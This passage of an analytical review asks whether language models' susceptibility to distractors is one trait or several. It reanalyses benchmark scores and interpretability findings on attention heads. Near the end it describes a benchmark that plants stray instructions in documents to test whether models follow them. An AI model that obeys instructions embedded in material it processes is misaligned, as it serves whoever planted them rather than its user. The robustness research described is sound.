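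The comparison is weaker evidence against a common distractibility trait, because only two of the 13 tests involve distractors and it evaluates all five groups together. General capability also affects the overall scores and could hide a smaller trait, and on the flanker test two-thirds of the models were near chance even without conflict. Grouping the tests by the form of the answer, such as choosing a label or recalling a list, gave a slightly larger gain of 4.6%, though this could also be due to chance.

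Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with effects instead of overall scores, using one key effect from each of 12 tests. Parallel analysis kept a single dimension, and the psychological groups again made no reliable difference to the predictions. A single dimension could reflect a distractibility trait, but this one has no clear interpretation because only the Stroop and flanker effects measure how much distraction harms performance. The others include how much better models repeat digits forwards than backwards, how many words they gain per round of learning a list, and how accurately they answer questions about stories in which people hold false beliefs.

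CogBattery also leaves out most of the cases that matter for document search and similar products. None of its tests uses extra clauses in a maths problem, retrieved passages or long filler as distractors. Nearly all the models ran with a context of 4,096 tokens, which is too short for most long-context tests. CogBattery also tested no closed models, such as GPT or Gemini.

### Memory, control and reasoning

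Working memory may be another common cause. In people, it is linked to the ability to ignore distractors, as Meier's question about the attention-distractibility trait suggests. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in six models, a small and a large version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The memory tests included repeating digits in order and in reverse, and remembering words while judging whether sentences made sense. The other two tests were a flanker test with letters and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player must infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

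The models matched or exceeded people on most memory tests, but on the flanker test they were right on only 40–60% of conflicting trials, compared with 93–96% for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models' memory capacity is not related to the other two abilities as it is in people, but they do not report a correlation coefficient.

Their published scores show why such a relation would be hard to detect. All six models repeated 50 digits in order almost without error, so that test can't separate them. Card sorting was too hard under the basic instructions. Five of the six models were right on 30–32% of the cards and the sixth on 12%, while picking one of the three possible rules at random each time would be right on about a third.

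The tests that did separate the models give a less clear answer. In correlations calculated for this report from the published scores, accuracy at repeating 15 digits in reverse correlated with card sorting at 0.32 under the basic instructions, 0.74 when the instructions also explained a strategy, and 0.32 when they gave the same kind of advice under headings. With six models, the 95% interval around even the highest correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.97. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that memory and control are separate in language models, though it gives no good evidence that they are linked.

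De Langis and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 47.1% of conflicting flanker trials, and a reasoning version of it on 91.0%. On card sorting, the reasoning version did worse under the basic instructions, with 14% of cards right compared with 31% for the original. Both were close to 30% when the instructions included advice. Writing out the steps evidently helps a model find the middle letter, but in this case it didn't help the model infer and keep a rule over a long exchange.

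Reasoning does not always protect models against distractors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models that interpret images with reasoning versions of the same models. When the images were corrupted, the two versions lost about the same share of their performance, with an average gap of 1.3 percentage points. When the images contained irrelevant but meaningful objects or cues, the reasoning versions were consistently more sensitive than the originals. Corruption damages the image instead of adding a distractor, so these results don't compare the effects of two kinds of distractor, but they are a reason not to use one kind of robustness test as a stand-in for another.

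### Seven models and three kinds of distractor

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B that did so well on the flanker test, has by far the worst published losses in *Lost in the Noise*. DeepSeek made it by training the Llama model on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model.

That paper's benchmark, NoisyBench, consists of 11 existing datasets in four groups:

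- **Retrieval:** three sets of questions to answer from supplied documents.
- **Reasoning:** a set of logic and language puzzles, the 2025 problems of a US mathematics competition (AIME25), and graduate-level science questions.
- **Alignment:** questions about self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
- **Tool use:** TauBench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

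The researchers ran each dataset four times, once clean and once with each of three distractors: a random document, a random chat history, or a hard negative that a language model had written for the question. They discarded distractors that might help with the answer, which left 2,766 examples in each condition. They summarized each model's 11 scores with a harmonic mean, and the table shows the percentage by which each distractor lowered that mean.

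| Model | Clean mean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

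The paper contains no correlations between these columns. All the correlations below are new calculations from its published scores.

Across the seven models, the losses from random documents and from hard negatives correlate at 0.92. On its own, this would strongly support a single trait, because random documents and tailor-made hard negatives are very different distractors. The losses from random chats correlate less strongly with the other two, at 0.77 for random documents and 0.75 for hard negatives.

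But the correlations come almost entirely from the last row, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Without it, the 0.92 falls to 0.16, and the other two correlations become −0.10 and −0.47. For the six remaining models, the 95% interval around the 0.16 runs from −0.75 to 0.86.

That model's extreme losses are partly due to the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a score close to zero outweighs all the others. On the simulated shop, the model scored 10.2% without distractors, 1.7% with random documents and 0.8% with hard negatives. TauBench scoring is also strict, because a task counts as solved only if the model succeeds in every one of several attempts. Without the shop dataset, the model's loss from random documents falls from 64% to 33%, and its loss from hard negatives falls from 81% to 51%.

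An ordinary average avoids this problem. The next table gives the correlation between losses from random documents and losses from hard negatives under three scoring methods. The last column gives the partial correlation, controlling for the clean score.

| Score for the loss | All seven models | Without the distilled Llama | All seven, clean score held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the harmonic mean, as published | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
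| Percentage of the ordinary mean | 0.73 | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| Percentage points of the ordinary mean | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

The same 231 published scores thus give a near-perfect correlation or none, depending partly on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting score. The distilled Llama lost 12.3 points to random documents, less than Qwen3-4B and not much more than DeepSeek-R1. But it started from an average of only 48.5%, so it lost a quarter of its score. General capability alone could produce this pattern.

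The 0.56 that remains for the harmonic mean matches the value listed for a single trait in the table of hypotheses, but this is a coincidence, and it too falls, to −0.15, when the distilled Llama is removed. The shared clean score may also have raised the correlations in the first two columns.

### The same distractor on different tasks

Correlating score drops across tasks avoids the problem of the shared clean score, because each task has its own questions. It also addresses the original question more directly. If distractibility is one trait, a model whose score drops more than others' when random documents are added to retrieval questions should also have a larger drop when random documents are added to reasoning problems.

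For random documents, the average loss on the three retrieval datasets and the average loss on the three reasoning datasets, both in percentage points, correlate at −0.14. The table gives this correlation and those for the other pairs of task groups.

| | Reasoning | Alignment | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −0.14 | −0.34 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Alignment | | | −0.47 |

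If distractibility were a single trait, all six correlations should be positive, apart from chance. Four are negative, and the average is 0.03. At first sight, the two clearly positive correlations suggest two traits, one for retrieval and tool use, where the model works with supplied material, and another for reasoning and alignment.

However, a single model, this time DeepSeek-R1-0528, again has a large influence on the results. Random documents lowered its score by 29 points on MultihopRAG, one of the retrieval datasets, and by about 28 points on each of the two tool-use datasets, far more than for any other model. Without it, the correlation between retrieval and tool use falls from 0.86 to 0.06, and the correlation between retrieval and reasoning rises from −0.14 to 0.44. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 100% on two of the three alignment datasets, with and without random documents. This ceiling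 effect explains much of the negative correlation between alignment and the retrieval and tool-use groups.

Hard negatives and random chats give no clearer pattern. The correlation between losses on retrieval and on reasoning is −0.24 for hard negatives and 0.23 for random chats. If volume and competition are separate factors, losses to the same kind of distractor should correlate across tasks. These figures don't support that, but with seven models they can hardly refute it. The 95% interval around a correlation of −0.14 runs from −0.81 to 0.68, which includes both the 0.56 expected from a perfectly measured single trait with capability held constant and the zero expected from separate weaknesses.

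Some of the scores are noisy too. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points, and adding distractors lowers scores on it by 3 to 35 points. The 35-point drop is DeepSeek-R1's with hard negatives. Its score in that condition, 41.4%, is identical to its score with hard negatives on a retrieval dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Seven models are enough, however, to show that a model can resist one kind of distractor and not another. The clearest example is MultihopRAG, where random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 29 points and every other model's by at most 10. On the same questions, hard negatives lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 7 points and that of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 5, but lowered the other five models' scores by between 37 and 51. DeepSeek-R1 does not resist hard negatives on every task, though. On BBQ, they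 lowered its score from 93.0% to 33.7%, the largest fall of any model, while random documents lowered it by only 6 points. The paper's text attributes the fall to 33.7% to random distractors, but its table lists that score under hard negatives.

Such reversals can change which model is the better choice. On the three retrieval datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 79.0% on clean questions and gpt-oss-120b averaged 74.1%. Random documents lowered Gemini to 77.0% and gpt-oss to 67.1%, so a hospital that tested both models this way would choose Gemini and expect it to be less easily distracted. Hard negatives, which are passages on the right subject that don't answer the question, lowered Gemini to 44.8% and gpt-oss to 58.1%. If the hospital's search engine mostly returned passages like these, gpt-oss would give more correct answers.

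## Do the tests disturb the same parts of a model?

Gemini-2.5-Pro did better with random documents and gpt-oss-120b did better with hard negatives. This looks like two separate weaknesses, but the same components inside each model could cause both. Researchers can check this by finding the components that go wrong when they add one distractor, then testing whether the same components go wrong with another.

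A single mechanism could cause distraction across tasks within each model without distractibility being a single trait on which models differ, and the reverse is also possible. The table gives invented accuracy losses, in percentage points, for four models that are distracted both by irrelevant clauses in maths problems and by off-topic passages. In one hypothetical case, the same ten attention heads cause both losses in every model. In the other, a separate set of heads causes each loss.

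| Model | Shared heads: clauses | Shared heads: passages | Separate heads: clauses | Separate heads: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

In the case where both tests disturb the same attention heads, the two accuracy losses have a correlation of 0 across the four models. The heads malfunction in the same way in every model, but the accuracy lost depends on other things, such as how confident a model was in its arithmetic. Disabling the heads would remove both losses in all four models, but a test with distracting clauses wouldn't predict which model loses the most accuracy to distracting passages. In the case where the tests disturb separate heads, the correlation is 1, perhaps because developers who trained on messier text happened to reduce both losses. Disabling the heads behind one loss would leave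 the other unchanged.

### How to find the heads

Kukreja and colleagues looked for shared heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. All five are base models, with no further training to follow instructions.

A model predicts the next word from the state of its computation at the last position of the prompt. Each attention head adds something to that state, drawn from the earlier words it attends to. Researchers can calculate how far each addition, taken alone, raises or lowers the logit of a particular word. This is the head's direct contribution to that word. The scoring then has four steps:

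1. Run the question alone, for example "The capital of Germany is", and record each head's direct contribution to "Berlin".
2. Put irrelevant text before the question. Record the contribution again, along with the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text.
3. Subtract the second contribution from the first, and count the result as zero if the contribution rose.
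4. Multiply this fall by the attention share, and average over many prompts, half with a short sentence and half with a paragraph of about 100 tokens.

As a formula, the score of head h is

s(h) = average of a · max(0, c_clean − c_irrelevant)

where a is the attention share and c the direct contribution to the correct answer. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text, and whose contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that prompt. A head with the same fall but only 5% of its attention on the irrelevant text scores 0.015. Kukreja and colleagues call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

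### What intrusion heads do

When the question stands alone, these heads attend mostly to the question and to the marker at the start of the prompt. Adding a short irrelevant sentence reduces that attention by 9 to 25 percentage points, with the smallest drop in Llama and the largest in GPT-2 XL. The heads then raise the logits of words in the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to the correct answer.

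Kukreja and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text such as "Computers are useful" directly lowers the heads' support for a correct answer such as "Berlin". They split each head's output into what it drew from the irrelevant text and what it drew from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the direct contribution of twenty heads to the correct answer fell by 2.95 in total, and only 0.04 of the fall came from the irrelevant text. The rest came from weaker contributions by the words of the question and the last position. The irrelevant text mainly promotes its own words.

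This resembles Gao and colleagues' account of long contexts, in which the other passages lose whatever attention one passage gains. But the loss of support for the correct answer doesn't depend much on what the added text is about. When the researchers compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length, the words of the irrelevant sentences still gained, but much of the difference in support disappeared.

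Short irrelevant sentences lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Replacing the outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads with their outputs from a clean run reversed 24% of this fall in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with twenty other heads from the same layers reversed between 7% and 16%. In Qwen, the irrelevant sentences raised the logit, so there was no fall to reverse. The highest-scoring heads matter, but in Llama and Mistral most of the interference goes through other parts of the model.

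### The same ten heads on six tasks

To see whether different tasks disturb the same heads, Kukreja and colleagues repeated the scoring on six tasks in four models, leaving out GPT-2 XL. One task was recalling facts, and another was identifying the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other four were GSM-IC and GSM-DC, which add irrelevant statements to maths problems; PubMedQA with irrelevant abstracts; and HotpotQA, whose questions each need two supporting passages, to which the researchers added unrelated passages.

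They compared the ten highest-scoring heads on each task with the ten highest-scoring heads on factual recall, making five comparisons for each model and 20 in all. All ten heads matched in 15 comparisons, and nine matched in the other five. Two random sets of ten among Llama's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. This is the best evidence so far that irrelevant clauses and irrelevant passages disturb the same part of a model.

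The overlap may be less impressive than it looks. A head can score highly only if it adds directly to the logit of the correct answer, and most heads that do so strongly are in the late layers. In the four models, between 14 and 19 of the 20 highest-scoring heads were in the last third of the layers. If a few late heads add much of the correct answer's logit on every question, they will tend to rank highest on every task, even when the distractors do their harm in other parts of the model.

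A comparison with retrieval heads, which attend to the answer when the prompt contains it and then promote it, counts against this explanation, at least in part. The researchers ranked retrieval heads with a score that, like the intrusion score, combines attention with direct contribution. A generally busy head should rank high on both scores, but the top twenty retrieval heads and the top twenty intrusion heads shared only three to six members, depending on the model.

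Another doubt is whether the sets are stable. Kukreja and colleagues also drew fresh samples of prompts from the factual-recall task and selected the top twenty heads each time. The Jaccard overlap between these sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) was 0.67 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia, or about 16 and 13 shared heads out of twenty. It is odd that two samples from one task overlap less than the top-ten sets from two quite different tasks, which share nine or ten heads. The top ten may be more stable than the next ten, and random halves of the factual-recall prompts ranked all heads almost identically, but an independent replication would be useful.

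The heads can also change with training. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version shared only about six of their top ten late heads on identical prompts, after retrieval heads were excluded. Most products use instruction-tuned models, so some of the heads found in a base model may be the wrong ones to repair.

### Blocking the heads from the context

Overlap shows that several tasks disturb the same heads, but it doesn't show that these heads cause the wrong answers. To test this, Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the context in about ten intrusion heads per model. They chose these heads on factual recall, excluding retrieval heads, and used the same set for all four downstream benchmarks.

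Blocking has two effects, because a head's attention weights must still add up to one. Let a be the share of attention that went to the context, P what the head added from the context and U what it added from everything else. The output changes from P + U to

U / (1 − a)

If a is 0.2, the head's output loses everything it took from the context, and the rest grows by 25%. In separate tests of the two changes on factual recall, removing P accounted for most of the reduction in support for the distractor, and amplifying U raised the heads' direct support for the correct answer.

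The block recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on GSM-DC, 59% on GSM-IC, 49% on HotpotQA and 63% on PubMedQA, an average of 57%. A broader block of twenty heads, which included some retrieval heads, recovered only 31%, so the benefit doesn't come from cutting the model off from its context in general. The original heads were chosen using facts about capitals, so blocking them would be unlikely to help with school maths and biomedical abstracts if the four losses had unrelated causes.

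The averages conceal very uneven results, however. The next table gives exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, in percent, with four and with eight added paragraphs.

| Model | Clean | Four paragraphs: distracted → blocked | Eight paragraphs: distracted → blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 22 → 52 |
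| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 18 → 38 |

The block recovered most of the loss in every model with eight paragraphs, but almost none of it with four, even though the models had already lost between 10 and 32 points. With the block in place, the three models with the larger losses scored higher with eight paragraphs than with four. The pattern was the same on PubMedQA. Mistral fell from 86% to 58% with either two or four irrelevant abstracts, but the block recovered none of the 28 points with two abstracts and 21 of them with four. If irrelevant passages did harm mainly through the ten heads, the block should have helped in both cases.

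Some of the averages are also fragile. The GSM-IC figure comes from two models, Llama and Mistral. The 63% for PubMedQA falls to 45% in a second summary that uses only the conditions with results for every intervention. Using the 45% lowers the overall average to about 52%. The averages leave out conditions in which the distractor did no harm, because there was no lost accuracy to recover. In one of these, Pythia with a single added abstract, the block lowered accuracy from 66% to 57%.

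Blocking the heads also did surprisingly little on the kind of prompt the researchers used to choose them. Short irrelevant sentences lowered Llama's logit for the correct fact by 1.45 on average, and blocking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. In the harder benchmarks, where the added paragraphs contain plausible answers, blocking may help mainly by stopping the model from copying one of those answers. If so, it would be less useful against irrelevant text in general.

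Kukreja and colleagues report a much higher recovery, 98%, after replacing the model's whole state at the last position with the state from a clean run. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because in Llama they made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, so the model had almost finished answering the clean question before the distracted computation could affect the result.

### Do the shared heads produce a trait?

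Kukreja and colleagues studied effects within each model and did not ask whether models with more active intrusion heads are more distractible. Their published figures allow a rough check. If the heads' attention to irrelevant text determined how distractible a model is, the models whose heads shifted the most attention to it should have lost the most support for the correct answer. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B had the largest shifts in attention, 25 and 23 percentage points, but they lost the least support. The correct answer's logit fell by 0.38 in GPT-2 XL and rose by 0.52 in Qwen. Llama had the smallest shift and the largest fall. Logits aren't strictly comparable between models, and five models are very few, but these figures give no sign that the heads' activity ranks models by distractibility.

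The accuracy losses look more like a trait, but only because of one model, as with the seven models of NoisyBench. With eight added paragraphs on HotpotQA and four added abstracts on PubMedQA, the losses of the four models correlate at 0.96. Pythia lost 24 points on HotpotQA and 2 on PubMedQA, while the others lost 48 to 50 and 22 to 30. Pythia was also much the weakest model on the clean questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. Without it, the correlation across the remaining three models is −0.28.

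### A second route through the model

Niu and colleagues found that language models raise the logit of any token that has already appeared in the context, an effect they call contextual entrainment. It doesn't require a repeated pattern or any link to the question. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of a random word placed before the question rose by about 4 on average, while that of the correct answer fell by about 1.2. The distracting words usually started with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100.

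The researchers looked for the heads responsible by giving each of Llama's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and choosing the settings with gradient descent, the method used to train the model. The procedure rewards a wide gap between the logits of the correct word and the distracting word, and penalizes switching off many heads. It selected 36 heads for questions about capital cities.

One prompt states that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asks for the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most likely continuations in the intact model, but fell to 53rd and 68th with the 36 heads turned off. Across all the test questions on capitals, turning off the heads moved the distracting word's average rank from 38th to 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without any context. Performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation dropped by 3% at most.

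Kukreja and colleagues found that none of the 36 entrainment heads was among their twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B. This lack of overlap is weak evidence of a difference, because two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and would share none about half the time. The heads' positions are better evidence, since seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

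| | Intrusion heads | Entrainment heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Contribute less to the correct answer when irrelevant text takes some of their attention | Promote words that have already appeared in the prompt |
| Method of discovery | Scoring each head separately | Searching for a set to switch off together |
| Position in Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly the last third of the layers | Mostly earlier |
| Across tasks | Nine or ten of the top ten shared | A different set for each type of fact |

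Distractors therefore seem to affect the answer in at least two ways, by promoting the wrong words and by weakening support for the right one. The two overlap, since intrusion heads also do some promoting. The comparison covers only one model and one type of fact, and the two methods might have identified different heads even if both had been used to study the same effect.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. Niu and colleagues repeated their search for entrainment heads on 15 types of fact, and found 30 heads for the languages of countries and 110 for the makers of products. They conclude that entrainment heads are specific to each task. If even questions about capitals and currencies use different heads, distraction looks more like the result of many small flaws, as in Thomson's theory of test scores.

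But some of that variety is probably noise from the search. The original search selected 36 heads, while five further runs on capital cities alone selected between 60 and 96 each, and the Jaccard overlap between any two of those five was only 0.32 to 0.55. Until searches on the same task agree, differences between tasks can't establish that the heads are specific to each task. The researchers also found some overlap between types of fact.

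### Stroop conflict and long filler

Kukreja and colleagues used no tasks with a Stroop conflict, and the intrusion score can't easily be extended to such a task. One factor in the score is the attention a head gives to irrelevant text, but in a Stroop prompt the misleading meaning belongs to a word the model needs to read.

Wang used a method called patching, which copies parts of the model's internal state from a neutral prompt into a conflicting one, to trace where interference arises when a glossary redefines a familiar word. Nearly all of the gap between the two prompts closed when Wang copied the state at the word being redefined, its new meaning in the glossary, and the redefined word in the question together. All three words are essential to the task. The interference therefore seems to arise while the model processes relevant words, so blocking the heads from irrelevant context would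 not prevent it.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points to a further difference. It tested a model that takes images as well as text on pairs of consecutive Stroop trials. The researchers identified a group of features, recurring patterns of activity inside the model, that were more active on a conflicting trial when the previous trial had also been conflicting. Switching them off raised errors on conflicting second trials from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching trial, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after another conflicting trial. Errors on matching trials barely changed.

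These features appear to protect the model against conflict, whereas blocking intrusion heads improves answers. A model could therefore do badly on Stroop because the protection is weak and badly with irrelevant passages because its intrusion heads are too active, and the two problems need not be related. The features were active in many unrelated contexts, though, so they may also protect against other distractors. Switching them off while adding irrelevant passages would test that.

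Long filler is also a doubtful case. Kukreja and colleagues varied the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens and found that, after about 50 tokens, the correct answer's logit stopped falling and the intrusion heads stopped shifting attention. More text only increased copying. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 points of accuracy when repeated filler grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. If the effect on intrusion heads levels off at about 50 tokens, something else must explain that loss.

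### Five kinds of load

Gupta and colleagues asked whether the five changes that CogLoadBench makes to a prompt have a common effect on a model's internal activity. They took the idea from research on learning, which separates the difficulty of a task from extraneous load, the extra effort caused by poor presentation. The table gives the average accuracy loss across five models, in percentage points.

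| Kind of load | Maths problems | Chains of statements | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors (50 problems instead of 1; 20 for analogies) | 14.0 | 14.7 | 37.2 |
| Distractors more similar to the target | 8.1 | −4.0 | 31.3 |
| A secondary task (the most harmful of three) | 6.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Steps of different problems shuffled together | 34.4 | 14.2 | 31.2 |
| A detail left for the model to infer | 7.9 | 36.9 | 11.3 |

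The secondary tasks were remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears, and multiplying 34 by 26. Only the first two rows of the table concern distractors, but the largest loss on maths came from shuffled steps, and the largest loss on chains came from missing details.

The researchers also built an Extraneous Load Score for each model. They ran the model once on each prompt, without letting it answer, and calculated 30 features of its internal activity. These describe how strong and how concentrated the activity is, how much it changes from layer to layer, and how closely the representation of the context matches that of the question. They then trained a small neural network on these features to tell the harder version of each prompt from the easier one.

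AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen high-load prompt above a randomly chosen low-load one, so guessing gives 50%. After training on two types of problem and testing on the third, AUC was 80.5% for chains, 76.1% for maths and 70.8% for analogies, compared with 89% to 95% when the training data covered all three. The trace of a given load therefore carries over fairly well between quite different tasks.

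The score reflects more than difficulty. Harder maths problems and analogies, presented in the same way, lowered accuracy by 17 and 57 points respectively. But the score moved by only about 6% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, rising for maths and falling for analogies.

The harder test left out one kind of load during training. The table compares the result with those from ordinary training and from training that included four pairs of prompts of the missing kind. All figures are AUC in percent.

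| Kind of load | Included in training | Left out | Four pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| More similar distractors | 93.3 | 57.9 | 75.5 |
| Secondary task | 100.0 | 45.8 | 97.1 |
| Shuffled order | 99.9 | 75.4 | 98.4 |
| Detail to infer | 71.8 | 47.0 | 53.9 |

After training on four of the five kinds, the network recognized the fifth almost perfectly when it was a larger number of distractors and moderately well when it was shuffled order. On each of the other three kinds, it did little better than guessing, or slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single internal direction represents extraneous load.

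Adding distractors lowered the average strength of internal activity by more than nine standard deviations, while making the same number of distractors more similar to the target changed none of the four groups of features by more than 0.14 standard deviations on average. This fits the hypothesis that volume and competition are separate factors. It could also reflect the choice of features, since most of them are averages over long stretches of the prompt, which naturally change when the prompt becomes many times longer.

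A trace is also weaker evidence than an intervention. The researchers tried to reduce load by suppressing the direction in the model's activity that predicted it. They tested this on questions about contracts and scientific papers, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a reference answer. The average gain over twelve settings was 0.42 points. On the contracts, adding 49 random passages lowered the two models' scores by 29 and 26 points. Suppressing the direction recovered 0.4 and 0.9 points, gains not much larger than their standard errors. Either whatever the direction detects causes little of the loss, or this intervention fails to reach it.

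### How both results can be true

The shared heads suggest one mechanism, while the load scores suggest several. Kukreja and colleagues tested only irrelevant text, so their results are compatible with the load score's failure to carry over to secondary tasks and missing details. The two results disagree only about similarity. The same intrusion heads responded to unrelated sentences and to look-alike material in GSM-DC, but the number and similarity of distractors were almost unrelated in the load score results.

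The explanation may be that the two methods measure different stages of processing. Intrusion heads act at the last position, where the model produces its answer, whereas the load score summarizes activity across the prompt and all the layers. Long unrelated text and a single misleading passage could disturb early processing in different ways and still weaken the answer through the same late heads. A change in about 1% of the heads at one position would hardly show up in averages over a whole prompt. If this is right, models would probably differ in both broad distractibility and narrower weaknesses, as in a bifactor model, but only if they differ in how much of the disturbance their late heads let through.

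Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so a researcher could test this explanation by blocking the intrusion heads while the model works on CogLoadBench, once with more distractors and once with more similar distractors. If the heads are the common final stage, blocking them should recover a similar share of the performance lost in each case. Gupta and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, so the researcher would first have to find the intrusion heads in that version.

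## Do the weaknesses change together when a model changes?

Blocking a few attention heads is one way to change a model and see on which tasks it becomes more or less distractible. Developers also change models in more ordinary ways, such as making them larger, letting them reason longer before answering, and training them on new material. If distractibility is one trait, a change that makes a model less distractible on one task should tend to make it less distractible on others.

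### What a change can show

The argument runs as follows:

1. If distractibility is a single trait, the cost on every distraction test depends partly on it.
2. A change that lowers the trait therefore lowers every cost, most of all on the tests with the highest loadings.
3. Some change, such as extra training, has lowered the cost on one test.
4. So the same change should have lowered the costs on the other tests.

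A change that reduces one weakness but not another doesn't rule out a single trait, because the change may not have acted on the trait. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of maths problems with irrelevant clauses. Before training, the clauses lowered the model's score by 20 points. Now they lower it by 5, but irrelevant passages still lower it by 12. Separate weaknesses would produce this result, but so would a single trait if the training had taught the model something useful only in maths problems, such as skipping any sentence about a person whom the question doesn't mention. In the factor model, the training would then have changed e, the test-specific part of the drop in score, and left D, the shared trait, as it was.

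If distractors hurt a model less on several tasks after training, the result is also ambiguous, because the training may have raised the model's general capability. A researcher can check for this by also testing the model without distractors, and by training a second copy for just as long on problems without them.

A thorough study would train four copies of a model, each on a different one of the four kinds of distractor, and measure how much all four kinds reduce each copy's performance. If distractibility is a single trait, all 16 performance losses should shrink. If the weaknesses are separate, only the four that match the training should shrink. One failure to transfer would be weak evidence against a single trait, but 12 would be hard to reconcile with it.

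### Larger models

*Lost in the Noise* tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on NoisyBench. Distractors generally hurt larger models' performance less, and the trend was similar for random documents, random chats and hard negatives. The clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical.

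Su and colleagues found the opposite in the same family when the distractors were stray instructions. They planted three notes in each document, drawn from a pool of more than 40 that includes requests for a poem and for an explanation a child could follow. A model passes only if it carries out the user's task, ignores all three notes and keeps the right format. When the models answered without reasoning first, the average pass rate was 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 59.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

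Pass rates alone don't show how much distraction lowers a model's performance. But the largest model probably does the tasks without distractions at least as well as the smallest, and if so, distraction lowers its pass rate by at least 28 points more.

Larger Qwen3 models lose less performance to one kind of distraction but more to another. Stroop interference may also fall with size, but the evidence for this from the largest models in *CogBattery* is not reliable.

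Opposite trends rule out a single trait that tracks size, meaning one number that falls, or rises, as models grow and takes every distraction cost with it. They don't rule out a trait measured with size removed. Suppose the cost of random documents has loadings of 0.6 on distractibility and −0.6 on capability, while the cost of stray instructions has loadings of 0.6 on both. The correlation between the two costs across models is then

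0.6 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.6 = 0

With capability held constant, the correlation between the two weaknesses is 0.36 / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.56. A researcher who tested models of all sizes would find the two weaknesses unrelated, even though models of equal capability would differ in a distractibility that affects both tests. Detecting that distractibility would require many models of similar capability. A single model family doesn't include enough of them, because it has only one model of each size.

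Greater capability could make some distractions more harmful. Children show no Stroop interference until they learn to read, because the word RED means nothing to them before then. Su and colleagues offer a similar explanation for stray instructions. They suggest that small models treat the whole document as a flat block of text, while larger ones work out its structure, separate the main text from the notes, and then act on the notes.

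#### Is obeying a stray note distraction?

Su and colleagues mark off the document as input, so most of their notes probably meet the definition of a distractor. But they also told the model that generated the documents to write notes that people would "subconsciously want to follow". If a user asks for help polishing a draft, and a colleague has written in it that it should stay under five sentences, a human assistant might reasonably take the remark as a sign of what the user wants. The remark would then be evidence about the correct output, and following it would be a defensible judgement about whose wishes matter.

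The benchmark therefore probably measures both how easily irrelevant text affects a model and how readily the model treats any request as addressed to it. Developers train models to do what they are asked, which would plausibly strengthen the second tendency without affecting the first. A test that measured only distraction might not show the Qwen3 trend, which is a good reason not to count the trend as strong evidence against a single trait.

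#### A look at the probabilities

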